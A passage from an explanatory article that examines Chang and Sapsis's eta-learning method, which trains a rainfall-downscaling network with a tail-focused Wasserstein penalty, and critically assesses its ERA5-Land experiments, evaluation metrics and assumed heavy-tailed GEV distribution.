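A rough calculation shows that a small error on ordinary days can raise the divergence more than a tenfold underestimate of dangerous ones. Suppose the reference puts the chance of a peak above 200 mm at 1 in 1,000, and the network puts it at 1 in 10,000. If we sort days only by whether they pass 200 mm, the divergence is about 0.0014. Suppose another network gets the extremes right but puts 45% of days above the reference median instead of 50%. If we sort days only by whether they pass the median, the divergence is about 0.0050, more than three times as large.

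One option is the L¹-log metric, which compares the logarithms of the two probability densities without weighting them by the reference's probability. A tenfold disagreement then counts as 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, whether the rain is common or rare. Chang and Sapsis accept that this metric could work in principle, but it becomes infinite where one distribution has probability and the other has none. In the five-day example, the network never goes above 80 mm, so its density at 150 mm is zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The KL divergence has the same weakness. A network that has seen only ordinary days normally starts in this position, and an infinite loss can't guide its training. There are numerical workarounds, but both measures also need a reliable estimate of the density, which is hard to get from a handful of tail values.

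The Wasserstein distance avoids this because it measures how far probability has to move along the rainfall axis to turn one distribution into the other. *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests* (2015) describes it as a measure of "horizontal" discrepancies. KL and the log metric instead compare the heights of two curves at the same rainfall value. Between a peak of 80 mm and a target of 150 mm, the Wasserstein distance is 70 mm. It is finite and the direction to move is clear, even if the two curves never overlap. A computer can calculate it by sorting, without estimating densities. Chang and Sapsis also have theoretical reasons for the choice, which rest on assumptions about how the network errs on extreme days.

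### The tail cutoff

The plain Wasserstein distance still partly shares the KL problem, because small errors on ordinary days can add more to it than underestimated extremes. In the example above, the network that underestimates extremes has 0.09% of its probability in the wrong place. Moving that probability by 100 mm would add 0.09 mm to the distance. Errors of 5 mm on 5% of ordinary days would add 0.25 mm.

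In practice, then, Chang and Sapsis leave most of the distribution out. They choose a cutoff τ and average the gaps only above it:

$$\frac{1}{1-\tau}\int_{\tau}^{1}\left|F_{\text{model}}^{-1}(q)-F_{\text{ref}}^{-1}(q)\right|dq$$

With a cutoff of 0.6 in the five-day example, only the two wettest days count, so the penalty becomes (20 + 70)/2, or 45 mm.

Training then approximates the integral with a list of quantile levels between τ and 1. Chang and Sapsis say that τ is typically around 0.95 or 0.975. According to their supplement, the main rainfall run used 102 levels and a τ of 0.989, which corresponds to a peak of 150 mm. Had they spread the 102 levels evenly from 0 to 1, only one or two would have been above τ. For a later run with an assumed GEV distribution as the reference, they lowered τ to 0.95, or about 122 mm, and used 350 levels. In a small test problem, they kept some levels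 in the ordinary range but placed 126 of the 185 at or above 0.9.

Below the cutoff, the reference distribution has no direct effect on training, so a user needs to know only its upper end. Chang and Sapsis think the cutoff is acceptable because the method assumes that the pairs cover ordinary days well. But the paper's theorems concern the full Wasserstein distance, so they support the version with a cutoff only indirectly.

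### The training steps

Chang and Sapsis call their procedure Inference-Informed Continual Training. "Inference" is the usual term for running a network without changing it.

1. Train the baseline model on the pairs alone.
2. Run the network on every coarse map and record the peak of each map it draws.
3. Sort the peaks, and find the coarse map that sits at each of the chosen quantile levels.
4. In each of those maps, note which grid cell holds the peak.
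5. Adjust the weights to lower the loss, using the training pairs for the pair error and only the selected maps and cells for the Wasserstein penalty.
6. After ω adjustments, go back to step 2 with the current network, and continue until the planned number of adjustments is reached.

In step 3, the map at level q is the one ranked qN, rounded up, where N is the number of maps. With 9,044 maps and a level of 0.989, that is the 8,945th, which leaves the 100 highest-ranked maps available to select. The 102 levels in the main run therefore cover roughly one map each, and the algorithm allows two levels to fall on the same map.

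We can label the five invented days A to E, from the lowest peak to the highest, and follow them through one round with the cutoff still at 0.6. The selected days are D, with a peak of 50 mm and a target of 70 mm, and E, with a peak of 80 mm and a target of 150 mm. Each adjustment raises the peak cells of both. Day C isn't selected, but its peak also changes because the same weights generate its map. If E has reached 100 mm, C 62 mm and D only 58 mm by the next refresh, C ranks second and takes over the 70 mm target, and D drops out of the selection.

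The penalty acts on one cell per map, but the network can't change that cell alone because it is convolutional, meaning it applies the same small sets of weights at every position on the map. To raise one peak, training has to alter weights that also affect the surrounding cells and all the other days. The pair error increases when a change makes the output match the 180 known maps less closely. Training therefore tends to favor changes that strengthen rain where the coarse map is wetter than the examples, because the pairs constrain the network little there. This is presumably how a target for one cell produces a pattern that looks like a storm.

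### Why the baseline comes first

Chang and Sapsis warn that starting with random weights and training on both parts of the loss at once makes training oscillate or become unstable. In step 3, the network's own output determines which days should be extreme, and an untrained network might give its highest peak to a nearly dry day. The penalty would then push that day towards the top of the reference distribution, while the pair error, which includes similar dry days, would push it back down. As the ranking changed, other unsuitable days would take its place.

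The baseline model gets the peaks of record storms wrong, but it can still rank days correctly from wettest to driest, which is all the method needs from it. Once the baseline has learned how coarse maps relate to detailed ones, the days it ranks highest are much more likely to have actually been wet. But if it ranks a moderately wet day above an exceptionally wet one, the moderate day gets the larger target, and the error can't be detected from the reference distribution because it contains no dates.

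A related problem is that the adjustments can jump back and forth between cells without settling. Suppose two cells in a map have 80 and 79 mm of rain. The maximum depends only on the higher one, so the first adjustment acts on that cell alone. If that leaves the other cell higher, the next adjustment acts there instead. Step 4 prevents this jumping by keeping the list of peak cells fixed between refreshes. An observable such as the map's average wouldn't need this step, because every cell always contributes to it.

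If the refresh interval ω is too long, the network trains on an outdated ranking, but refreshing after every adjustment means running all the coarse maps through the network each time. The rainfall runs used ω = 30 and lasted 150 epochs, or complete passes through the training data. Adam, a standard optimisation method, set the size of each adjustment, with a learning rate of 0.0003. Chang and Sapsis trained the comparison baseline with the same configuration.

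### Setting λ

The pair error is in squared millimetres and the Wasserstein penalty is in millimetres, so there is no natural exchange rate between them. Even a change of units from millimetres to inches would alter the balance. Chang and Sapsis suggest comparing gradients instead. A gradient is the list of directions and strengths with which a quantity would have training change each weight, and its length measures the overall strength of the push. Their rule sets λ so that both pushes are about equally strong early in η-learning:

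$$\lambda=\frac{\lVert\nabla L_{\text{pairs}}\rVert}{\lVert\nabla L_{W_1}\rVert+\varepsilon}$$

The small number ε only prevents division by zero. If the pair error's gradient has length 2 and the penalty's has length 0.5, λ should be about 4. One can also update λ this way during training. The rainfall runs instead used λ = 1.

λ can make the penalty's push weaker or stronger, but it can't turn it in a better direction. If the wrong days are in the selection, a smaller λ only pushes the wrong days more gently. For this reason Chang and Sapsis rely mainly on training the baseline first and refreshing the selection, and treat λ as a secondary control.

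The researchers tested how much the value of λ matters on a toy problem, in which the input is a pair of numbers and the output is the height of a landscape with five smooth hills. None of the 100 training examples falls on one narrow hill, which represents the extreme event. They varied only λ, from 0.0001 to 10, and the model's distribution of heights stayed close to the true one across that range.

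The range is surprisingly wide, at five orders of magnitude, perhaps because a network flexible enough to fit all 100 examples and match the reference distribution at the same time can bring both parts of the loss nearly to zero, and then their relative weights hardly matter. The weighting may matter more for rainfall, because a coarse map doesn't fully determine the detailed one and the coarse record can include the training days themselves. A day with a known detailed map could therefore also receive a target that contradicts it. The toy test also compared only the distribution of heights, which a network can get right even with the hill in the wrong place.

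### What the training costs

Matching the tail accurately takes many coarse maps, and computing gradients for all of them at every adjustment would need a lot of memory. To compute a gradient, the computer has to store the intermediate results of every layer of the network for every map, then work backwards through them. To compute only the peak, it can discard those results as it goes.

The procedure takes advantage of this difference. It runs all 9,044 coarse maps forwards to find the ranking, and works backwards only through the selected ones. Chang and Sapsis put the number of selected maps at about 226 in their cost analysis, which assumes a cutoff of 0.975, since 2.5% of 9,044 is 226. With the 102 levels that the supplement reports for the main run, it would be less than half that. If N is the number of coarse maps, m the number of selected ones, and C<sub>f</sub> and C<sub>b</sub>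 the costs of one forward and one backward pass, the penalty adds a cost per adjustment on the order of

$$N\,C_f + N\log N + m\,(C_f+C_b)$$

The middle term is for sorting. This is the case that takes the most computation, in which the ranking is refreshed at every adjustment. With a refresh every 30 adjustments, the 9,044 forward passes average about 300 per adjustment. The penalty adds no computation after training, and drawing a detailed map takes one forward pass, as it does for the baseline.

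### Shape from the pairs, size from the statistics

The two parts of the loss supply different information. Training without the Wasserstein penalty produces the baseline model, with its weak extremes. If the pair error were removed instead, a network could satisfy the penalty by drawing a dry map with a single cell at 150 mm. The peak would match the reference value exactly, but the map would not look like a storm.

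The reference distribution contains only the sizes of peaks and their frequencies, not when a peak occurs, where it lies or how the rain spreads around it. A compact storm and a sprawling one that both peak at 300 mm have the same observable, so the penalty doesn't distinguish between them. The spatial structure of the generated storms comes from the coarse map of the day, which shows roughly where the rain is, and from the training pairs, which show how coarse patterns turn into fine ones. Chang and Sapsis say this structure doesn't come from the Wasserstein term alone. Chu also describes learning the detailed patterns from paired maps and using the "point statistics" to constrain the extremes in them.

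All of those pairs may come from ordinary days. The statistics can determine how high a record peak should be, but the network still has to extrapolate the shape of a record storm from weaker ones. Sun and colleagues found little evidence of this kind of extrapolation in GraphCast. Real storms may change shape as they intensify, but the loss would not correct a network that only scaled up the rainfall values of an ordinary storm.

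The trained network also produces only one detailed map for each coarse map, so rerunning it on the same coarse map gives the same storm. To get the "thousands of possible realizations" of a 100-year event that Chang described to Chu, a user needs either many different coarse maps or many networks trained from different random starts. If the network matches the reference distribution, a day with a once-in-100-years peak should occur about once in every 36,525 coarse maps. The 9,044 maps in the rainfall experiments will most likely contain none, and collecting a thousand such days by plain sampling would take about 36 million maps.

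## The rainfall experiment and what "never observed" means in it

Chang and Sapsis tested η-learning on storms that had already happened. They left the detailed maps of almost all those storms out of the training pairs, but used the peak rainfall of every one to build the reference distribution. "Never observed" here means only that a storm's detailed map was missing from the training pairs. The loss still included how large the storms' peaks were and how often such peaks occurred.

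### A rectangle in the southern United States

The experiments use hourly ERA5-Land rainfall data for 1999 to 2023. Chang and Sapsis downloaded data for the whole U.S. mainland but ran all the rainfall experiments inside a rectangle from 30.8°N to 38.7°N and from 97.6°W to 81.7°W. It stretches from central Oklahoma to the western Carolinas and includes Dallas, St. Louis, Memphis and Atlanta. Chu and Adrien, however, both describe the demonstration as covering the continental United States.

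New York, the city in Chu's example of a 300 mm storm, is about 220 km north and 650 km east of the rectangle's edges. New Orleans lies just south of the rectangle, although Sapsis used Hurricane Katrina to explain the project to Chu. Chu also writes that a user can ask the trained algorithm what a once-in-a-century storm could look like in New York City. The network in the paper has no input for a city or a return period, so answering that question would require training a new network on a region that includes New York and searching its output for storms of the right rarity.

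The detailed maps have 80 by 160 cells, each 0.1° on a side. At this latitude, each cell measures about 11 km north to south and 9 km east to west, and the whole map covers about 1.3 million square kilometres. There are 9,044 daily maps, slightly fewer than the 9,131 days in those 25 years.

Chang and Sapsis made the coarse maps by keeping every tenth cell in each direction, which leaves a grid of 8 by 16 cells. The retained cells are 90 to 110 km apart, so a storm 50 km wide can fall between them and not appear on the coarse map. With averaging, every storm would leave some trace.

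In another way, the set-up is easier than real downscaling. The 128 retained values are exact, and the weather is always in the same place on both maps, because one is a sample of the other. A climate model's coarse maps contain errors and don't match the actual weather day by day. Chang and Sapsis call well-aligned pairs a "crucial assumption" and note that such pairs are not always available.

### What a daily value measures

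Chang and Sapsis made each daily map from 24 hourly maps by keeping the highest value in each cell. In ERA5-Land, that value is close to the whole day's rainfall, rather than the rainfall of the wettest hour. According to ECMWF, which produces the dataset, each hourly value is a running total since midnight UTC, so the largest one comes at the end of the day. Midnight UTC is early evening in this region, so an evening storm can be split between two maps.

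Some archives convert the running totals to hourly amounts by subtracting each value from the next, as the German Climate Computing Centre (DKRZ) describes in its guide *ECMWF Reanalysis Products*. The daily maximum of those amounts would be the rainfall in the wettest hour. The size of the paper's numbers suggests that it used running totals instead. The highest cell value in the region passes the cutoff of 150 on about four days a year. That would be heavy but believable as a daily total in millimetres, but extraordinary as an hourly total averaged over roughly 100 square kilometres, since Zhengzhou's record hour brought 201.9 mm to a single gauge.

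ERA5-Land stores rainfall in metres, but the paper's figures make sense in millimetres. Multiplying by 1,000 converts the values, according to ECMWF's conversion guide. Each value is the average depth over a grid cell, according to mundialis, a German company that publishes a higher-resolution version of the data. A value of 150 mm in one cell is therefore about 15 million cubic metres of water.

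The way ERA5-Land labels its hours could also affect the extremes, because the value labelled midnight holds the total for the day that has just ended. If Chang and Sapsis grouped the hours from midnight to 11 p.m., each cell received either the previous day's total or nearly all of the current day's, whichever was larger. A storm that dropped 200 mm on Monday would then appear again on Tuesday's map. Grouping the hours from 1 a.m. to midnight would avoid this, since the maximum would be the day's own total. ECMWF's ready-made daily statistics for ERA5-Land leave out rainfall and other accumulated quantities, so users have to group the hours themselves.

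### Unseen maps and known statistics

Chang and Sapsis assume that a user has 50 coarse maps for every detailed one, and so take only 180 training pairs, all from the first half of 1999. Those months include just one month of the Atlantic hurricane season, June, so the network probably had no detailed map of a hurricane coming ashore. The rest of the record still entered the training in other forms:

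| | First half of 1999 | Rest of the 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse daily maps | 180 | 8,864 |
| Detailed daily maps | 180 | None |
| Highest rainfall of each day | In the reference distribution, undated | In the reference distribution, undated |

For the wettest day of the 25 years, the training data included the coarse map, and the day's peak was the highest value in the reference distribution. The training data lacked the detailed map and the link between the coarse map and the peak. Chu reports that the team computed its statistics from the full record.

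Chang told Chu that the aim is to model "extreme, unprecedented events that no one has seen before". No target in the first two rainfall experiments exceeds the highest peak in the record, so the model doesn't have to generate such events until a later experiment, which assumes a heavier tail.

The arrangement is also somewhat artificial. Chang and Sapsis needed the detailed maps to find the highest of 12,800 cells on each of 9,044 days, and anyone who has those maps could train on all of them. A user who had only half a year of detailed maps would need to get the peaks from another source.

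### Did the 180 pairs contain an extreme?

In all their test problems, according to Chang and Sapsis, the extreme events of interest are "entirely absent from the dataset". Chu is more careful and writes that the six months contained "few or no examples" of the most extreme rainfall. The difference is easy to check roughly. The cutoff of 150 mm is the 0.989 quantile, so 1.1% of days exceed it. If the 180 days were independent draws from the full record, the chance that none of them did would be

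$$0.989^{180}\approx 0.14$$

On average, 180 such days would include two above the cutoff.

Real wet days cluster, which makes a gap more likely to occur by chance. If days above 150 mm always came in pairs, because storms lasted two days or because the midnight value counted them twice, the chance of none would rise to about 37%. The season also matters and could raise or lower the figure. Counting the actual days would settle this, and Chang and Sapsis have put the data in a public archive. Until someone reports that count, Chu's wording is safer.

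By the same arithmetic, with 180 independent examples and 90% confidence, their Theorem 4 applies only to events with a daily chance of 0.06% or less, or at most about once in 4.7 years. An event at that limit would occur on about five days in the whole record. At the 150 mm cutoff, where the Wasserstein penalty starts to act, the examples more likely than not include an extreme, but the theorem assumes they contain none.

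The network still had to go beyond its examples. If we draw 180 days at random from 9,044, on average about 49 of the remaining days will have a higher peak than any of the days drawn. The network therefore probably had to produce several dozen detailed maps with higher peaks than any in its training pairs. This does test extrapolation from a small sample, but all of those peaks had already occurred in the same region and the same 25 years.

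### Matching the tail

After training, Chang and Sapsis ran all 9,044 coarse maps through both networks and compared the distributions of the resulting peaks with the true one. They write that the baseline model "completely misses the true distribution". The η-learning network closely matches the true distribution above 150 mm.

Training reduced this same gap, on the same coarse maps and against the same peaks, so the close match shows only that the procedure works as designed. The pair error could have prevented this, but the match still isn't evidence of how the network performs on new days. A stricter test would take the reference distribution and the coarse maps from the first half of the record and compare the network's peaks with those of the second half.

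The results below the cutoff are more informative because the penalty has no direct effect there. Even on these ordinary days, the η-learning network's peaks were closer to the true distribution than the baseline's. Training on the wettest hundred days probably raised the peaks of other wet days too, which the baseline had presumably also made too low.

Chang and Sapsis also checked two quantities that the loss doesn't contain. For a map with cell values u₁, u₂ and so on, and a threshold t, they are

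$$m(t)=\frac{\sum_{u_i\ge t}u_i}{\text{number of cells with }u_i\ge t},\qquad c(t)=\frac{\sum_{u_i\ge t}u_i}{\sum_i u_i}$$

The conditional mean is the average rainfall in the cells at or above the threshold. The weighted coverage is the share of the map's total rain that fell in those cells. For example, on an invented map of five cells with 20, 40, 100, 160 and 180 mm of rain, a threshold of 154 mm gives a conditional mean of 170 mm and a weighted coverage of 340/500, or 68%.

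The thresholds ranged from 154 to 214 mm. η-learning's conditional mean was consistently closer to the truth than the baseline's. But this measure is less independent of the training than the other one, because when only one cell in a map passes the threshold, the conditional mean is the peak, and training had already fitted the peaks through the penalty.

Results were mixed for weighted coverage, which depends more on how far the heavy rain spreads. At lower thresholds, η-learning matched the true distribution less well than the baseline did. At higher thresholds, the baseline's distribution collapsed to a single value because almost none of its maps contained rain that heavy, while η-learning still gave a usable approximation. Chang and Sapsis expected η-learning to be weaker on coverage because nothing in the loss enforces it. This weakness still matters to a planner who needs to know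 the total volume of water.

### Errors cell by cell

The comparisons so far ignore whether the rain is in the right place. To measure that, Chang and Sapsis set each generated map beside the true map for the same day and calculated the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error over all cells and days. Over the full set it was 2.878 mm for the baseline and 3.112 mm for η-learning, an increase of 8.13%. They repeated the calculation for groups of days, sorted by their true peak:

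| Days, by true peak | Number of days | Baseline error | η-learning error | Increase | Baseline similarity | η-learning similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9,044 | 2.88 mm | 3.11 mm | 8.1% | 0.947 | 0.944 |
| Lowest 70% | 6,331 | 1.74 mm | 1.85 mm | 6.2% | 0.966 | 0.964 |
| Lowest 90% | 8,139 | 2.34 mm | 2.51 mm | 6.9% | 0.954 | 0.951 |
| Highest 5% | 453 | 6.47 mm | 7.13 mm | 10.2% | 0.877 | 0.873 |
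| Highest 2.5% | 227 | 7.19 mm | 7.93 mm | 10.3% | 0.876 | 0.873 |
| Highest 1% | 91 | 7.90 mm | 8.63 mm | 9.2% | 0.871 | 0.869 |

Some increase is expected because the baseline was trained only to minimise squared error, which favours blurred storms over sharp but misplaced ones.

But the increase in error on the wettest days most likely means that the network often adds about the right amount of rain in the wrong place. The baseline leaves out most of the peak rain. If η-learning had put the missing rain in the right cells, its error on those days should have fallen below the baseline's, unless it had become much worse elsewhere on the map. Instead it was 9–10% higher. For the wettest 1% of days, the added squared error is about 154,000 mm² per map, roughly the same as seven cells each being wrong by 150 mm.

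The similarity columns use the structural similarity index, a measure borrowed from image processing. It compares two maps window by window, with windows of 7 by 7 cells. If m₁ and m₂ are the average rainfall in a window on the two maps, s₁² and s₂² the variances, and s₁₂ the covariance, the score for that window is

$$\frac{(2m_1m_2+C_1)(2s_{12}+C_2)}{(m_1^2+m_2^2+C_1)(s_1^2+s_2^2+C_2)}$$

C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1. The final score is the average over all windows and all days.

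Chang and Sapsis conclude from the index's small drop, from 0.947 to 0.944, that η-learning reduces accuracy mainly in the amounts of rain, not in its local pattern. The index may be too insensitive to support a much stronger conclusion. A window that is dry on both maps scores exactly 1, so dry areas raise the average. If the windows slide one cell at a time, a map has 11,396 windows and any one cell belongs to at most 49, so the core of a storm has very little influence on the average.

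In the table, the baseline maps for the wettest 1% of days, which leave the extremes out, score 0.871, and the η-learning maps, which contain extremes, score 0.869. Because these scores are almost equal, the index can't be used to judge whether the added storms look real. The scores do rule out the possibility that the penalty ruined the rest of the map.

### Three sample days

Chang and Sapsis show four maps for each of three days they selected: the coarse map, the true detailed map, and the detailed maps from the two networks. A real extreme occurred on two of the days. The baseline missed both. η-learning produced an extreme on both days, but not quite where the rain had fallen.

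On the third day, η-learning also produced an extreme, but the true map had none. The baseline, which produced nothing unusual, was closer to the true map. Chang and Sapsis don't count this as a failure of the method, because it only has to get the overall frequency of extremes right.

That defence works if the purpose is to collect possible storms, because a planner doesn't need each storm to match a particular date, but it fails for the usual purpose of downscaling, which is to recover what happened on a given day. If the network produces the right total number of days above 150 mm, then for every extreme it generates on a day that had none, it must miss a real extreme on another day. Three hand-picked examples can't show how common these errors are.

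The coarse maps cause part of the problem. Two days can look alike at 8 by 16 cells even if only one has a violent storm between the retained points, and the network then has to produce nearly the same output for both.

### Generating new coarse maps

The supply of coarse maps is limited, so in the second rainfall experiment Chang and Sapsis trained another network to make new ones, using a technique called flow matching.

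A flow-matching generator learns to turn random noise into examples that resemble its training data. In training, the computer takes a map of pure noise z and a real map x, chooses a time t between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

$$x_t=(1-t)\,z+t\,x$$

The network is trained to predict the difference x − z, the direction from the noise to the real map, from the mixture and the time. If a cell has a noise value of 1 and a real value of 21, the mixture at t = 0.25 is 6 and the correct answer is 20. To generate a new map, the computer starts from fresh noise at t = 0, which makes each map different, and follows the predicted directions in small steps until t = 1. Chang and Sapsis used 200 steps.

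They trained one generator on all 25 years of coarse maps and had it produce 9,044 new ones. They then passed these through the η-learning network from the first experiment without training it further. For comparison, they trained a second generator to make detailed maps directly, using only the 180 detailed maps from the first half of 1999, and had it produce 9,044 maps too.

Neither generator alone gave the right distribution of peaks. Coarse maps lack the fine detail in which extremes appear, and 180 examples were too few for the detailed generator. When the η-learning network sharpened the generated coarse maps, the distribution of peaks came close to the true one, including the tail.

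Chang and Sapsis trained further versions of the detailed generator on 2.5, 10 and 25 years of detailed maps to check that scarce data had caused its failure. With more data, the distribution of ordinary peaks moved steadily towards the true one and the tail grew heavier. With all 25 years, the tail fell off at about the true rate, as it did for the η-learning maps.

An ordinary generator can reproduce the tail of this record without a Wasserstein penalty if it has the full set of detailed maps. η-learning got a similar tail from half a year of detailed maps, but it also had 25 years of coarse maps and the statistics of 25 years of peaks. Its advantage is that it needs fewer detailed maps, which could be valuable where these are scarce but long coarse simulations and good statistics exist.

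Chang and Sapsis call the half-year generator the "true competitor" and say that those trained on more data only clarify its behaviour. The half-year comparison is equal in the number of detailed maps, but that generator had much less information overall because it had no coarse maps from the other years and no statistics about their peaks.

This experiment goes further than the first in that the η-learning network had not trained on these particular coarse maps, so its peaks were not fitted to them one by one. The test is still mild, since the generator had learned to imitate the maps on which η-learning had trained. An invented day also has no true detailed map, so cell-by-cell errors can't be calculated. The results can be assessed only by the distribution of peaks and the appearance of the maps, which Chang and Sapsis judge to be physically plausible.

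Chang and Sapsis present η-learning as a wrapper that could correct the output of any generator of coarse maps without changing the generator.

### Are the generated storms credible?

Adrien calls the scenarios credible, and Chu calls them plausible. In the preprint, Chang and Sapsis more modestly call the experiments "proof-of-concept validations", which fits evidence from one rectangle, one reanalysis and one six-month set of training pairs. Training on a different six months could give a different result, since pairs from July to December, for instance, would cover most of a hurricane season.

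At best, the network has learned how ERA5-Land, which comes partly from a physical model, distributes heavy rain over cells of about 100 square kilometres. Neither experiment compares a generated storm with rain gauges or radar. The network also works from rainfall alone, without wind, humidity or terrain, so nothing in it checks whether the atmosphere could supply the water for a storm it generates.

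The choice of baseline also limits the evidence. The baseline model used only the 180 pairs, while η-learning also used the statistics of the peaks, so its closer match to those statistics is unsurprising.

A stronger baseline would use the same information through simple scaling. One could rank the baseline's 9,044 maps by their peaks and scale each map so that its peak equals the value of the same rank in the reference distribution. If the baseline's wettest day peaked at 80 mm and the record's highest peak were 200 mm, every cell on that day's map would be multiplied by 2.5. This correction would match the distribution of peaks perfectly without new training, but it would keep the baseline's blurred shapes. If η-learning's storms were more realistic than these scaled ones, in their spread or sharpness, that would be evidence that the training adds something beyond the statistics it was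 given, which beating the uncorrected baseline doesn't show.

Outside opinion is of little help so far, because Chu quotes only Chang and Sapsis, who judge their own storms to be plausible. They have released the data, trained models and code under open licences, so another group could run the tougher comparison or repeat the experiment in a region that includes New York.

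## Where the statistics beyond the record come from

The targets in the first two rainfall experiments stop at the highest peak in the 25-year record. To generate a larger storm, a user has to supply a tail that extends past that peak. Chu writes that the method generates events with a given frequency, "such as once every 100 years". The network learns that frequency from the reference distribution, but 25 years of data can't determine it, so someone has to assume part of the tail.

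### A 100-year amount from 25 years of data

The imaginary gauge from the earlier table, with a location of 60 mm, a scale of 20 mm and a shape of zero, has a true 100-year rainfall of 152 mm. Suppose an engineer has 25 yearly maxima from this gauge and fits all three GEV parameters by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed data most probable. For a record of n years, the standard error of the estimated 100-year rainfall is then approximately

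$$\text{SE}\approx\sigma\sqrt{\frac{51.8}{n}}$$

With n = 25, the standard error is 29 mm, which gives a 95% interval of about 96 to 208 mm. At this gauge, that interval extends from below the 10-year rainfall to above the 1,000-year rainfall.

Most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the shape parameter. If the engineer knew that the shape was zero, the 51.8 in the formula would drop to 16.3 and the interval would narrow to 120–184 mm. The error shrinks only with the square root of the record's length, so an interval of plus or minus 10% would require about 340 years of data. The formula is also a large-sample approximation. With 25 values, the real interval usually extends further above the estimate than below it.

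A single storm can dominate a record this short. TU Delft's *Group assignment 2.7 Report* (2025), an exercise for engineering students, uses daily rainfall from 1999 to 2024 with a mean of 1.3 mm. The highest value is 771 mm, on 29 October 2024, the day of the catastrophic floods around Valencia, Spain. That day accounts for about 63% of the variance of all 8,382 values. A record for 1999 to 2023, the years that Chang and Sapsis used, would have ended ten months too early to include it.

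Estimating how often extreme events occur by counting them takes even more data than fitting a curve. According to Physics World, a 100-year event happens once per century on average, but a given century could easily have none, two or three, so around 1,000 years of simulation are needed. Even that would contain only about ten such events, with a typical counting error of about three.

### A tail adjusted by hand

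Chang and Sapsis went beyond the record in their third rainfall experiment. They kept the 180 training pairs, the 9,044 coarse maps and the network design, but replaced the reference distribution with a GEV distribution that they deliberately made heavier than the record's.

They first fitted a GEV to all 9,044 daily peaks, which gave a location of 25.077, a scale of 21.928 and a reported shape of −0.179. They then increased the scale by hand by 4, to 25.928, so that the distribution would extend past the range of the data. This moves every quantile 18% further from the location. Finally, they discarded the top 0.47% of the distribution, which they report as a cut at 258, and rescaled the rest so that its probabilities add up to 1.

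The published numbers reproduce that cut only if the shape is positive. The cut is the 0.9953 quantile, so

$$25.077+\frac{25.928}{0.179}\left[(-\ln 0.9953)^{-0.179}-1\right]\approx 258$$

Under the paper's formula, a shape of −0.179 would instead cap rainfall at 25.077 + 25.928/0.179, or about 170 mm, so a cut at 258 mm would have no effect. Before the hand adjustment, the cap would have been about 148 mm. A maximum-likelihood fit can't produce that cap, because it would be below some of the data: 1.1% of the days in the record exceed 150 mm.

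The likely explanation is a difference in sign convention. SciPy, a Python library that Chang and Sapsis mention using for other statistics, defines the GEV shape parameter with the opposite sign, and according to its documentation, sources differ on this. A value of −0.179 in SciPy's convention is +0.179 in the paper's formula, which gives the heavy tail that Chang and Sapsis intended.

With the positive shape we can work out how large a peak the assumed distribution gives at each level of rarity. After the cut, the value at level q is the original curve's value at 0.9953q. The table below shows the highest rainfall anywhere in the region, for days that come once in the given period on average:

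| Average time between such days | Without the cut | With the cut at 258 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 297 mm | 228 mm |
| 10 years | 509 mm | 254 mm |
| 25 years | 621 mm | 257 mm |
| 100 years | 830 mm | 258 mm |

Without the cut, the curve passes 258 mm on about 1.7 days a year and reaches 830 mm once a century. The cut leaves the 100-year peak only about 1 mm higher than the 25-year peak, so the size of a 100-year event in this experiment depends almost entirely on where Chang and Sapsis put the cut. They include one because any real dataset has an upper limit, but they give no physical argument for 258 mm. A planner who wanted the 100-year storm that Chu describes would need a better-founded distribution than this one.

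The fit is also inaccurate at lower levels because it uses every day's peak, so ordinary days largely determine the curve. Before the hand adjustment, the curve gives 111 mm at the 0.95 level (122 mm in the record) and 177 mm at the 0.989 level (150 mm in the record). The higher scale and the cut at 258 mm bring the 0.95 level to about 123 mm, close to the record, and the 0.989 level to 185 mm. The extra rain therefore comes almost entirely above the 0.95 level, where the Wasserstein penalty begins to act in this run.

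After training, the network's rainfall peaks had shifted towards the assumed distribution and had a heavier tail than the record. But the coarse maps still come from real days between 1999 and 2023, so the experiment adds no new weather situations. For many of the wettest days, the network generates higher peaks than actually occurred.

These maps are scenarios conditional on the assumed distribution, and Chang and Sapsis don't present them as forecasts. They write that the experiment "does not validate" either the distribution or the amplified rainfall, and that the maps provide no evidence that such extremes will occur or that their magnitudes are physically valid.

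### Maps from the wrong tail

To find out how much a mistaken tail matters, Chang and Sapsis trained five more networks on targets that mixed the record's tail with the assumed one:

$$Q_\alpha(q)=Q_{\text{record}}(q)+\alpha\left[Q_{\text{assumed}}(q)-Q_{\text{record}}(q)\right]$$

Here Q(q) is the target peak at level q. With α = 0 the target is the record's own tail, and with α = 1 it is the assumed GEV tail. Negative values make the tail lighter than the record's, and values above 1 make it heavier than the GEV. The researchers compared each network's maps with the true detailed maps for all 9,044 days, using the same error and similarity measures as before. The second column here is worked out from the published parameters:

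| α | Target peak at the 0.989 level | Root-mean-square error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 115 mm | 2.926 mm | 0.947 |
| −0.5 | 133 mm | 2.968 mm | 0.947 |
| 0.5 | 167 mm | 3.194 mm | 0.945 |
| 1.5 | 202 mm | 3.424 mm | 0.941 |
| 2 | 219 mm | 3.527 mm | 0.941 |

The error rises by 21% from the lightest tail to the heaviest, while the similarity index changes by less than 1%. A network with the wrong tail therefore produces maps that look about as realistic as the others, and a planner couldn't tell from the maps that their peaks were 50 mm too high. Errors are even harder to detect for storms beyond the record, because there are no true maps to compare with.

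The error column can't be used to identify the right tail either, because the correct value is α = 0 but α = −1 has the lowest error. With the record's own tail, the main experiment had an error of 3.112 mm, and the baseline, which has the weakest extremes, had 2.878 mm. (The main experiment used a different cutoff, so the comparison is rough.) Squared error is lower when storms are muted, so choosing a tail by minimising it would give one that is too light.

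The α = −1 case is also somewhat artificial. Based on the published figures, its target is about 121 mm at the 0.95 level and 115 mm at the 0.989 level, so the rarer day would have the lower peak, which can't happen in any real distribution.

*E4GEN* (2026) reports a related result for generators of time series. A standard diffusion model, which produces data by removing noise step by step, gave a lighter tail than the original data, and a version designed for heavy tails gave a heavier one. The paper concludes that more extreme values don't necessarily make the generated events more faithful to real ones.

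### Gauges, theory and simulated years

Chang and Sapsis largely let the user choose the reference distribution. They say that how to obtain a certified one depends on the application and is a question for future work.

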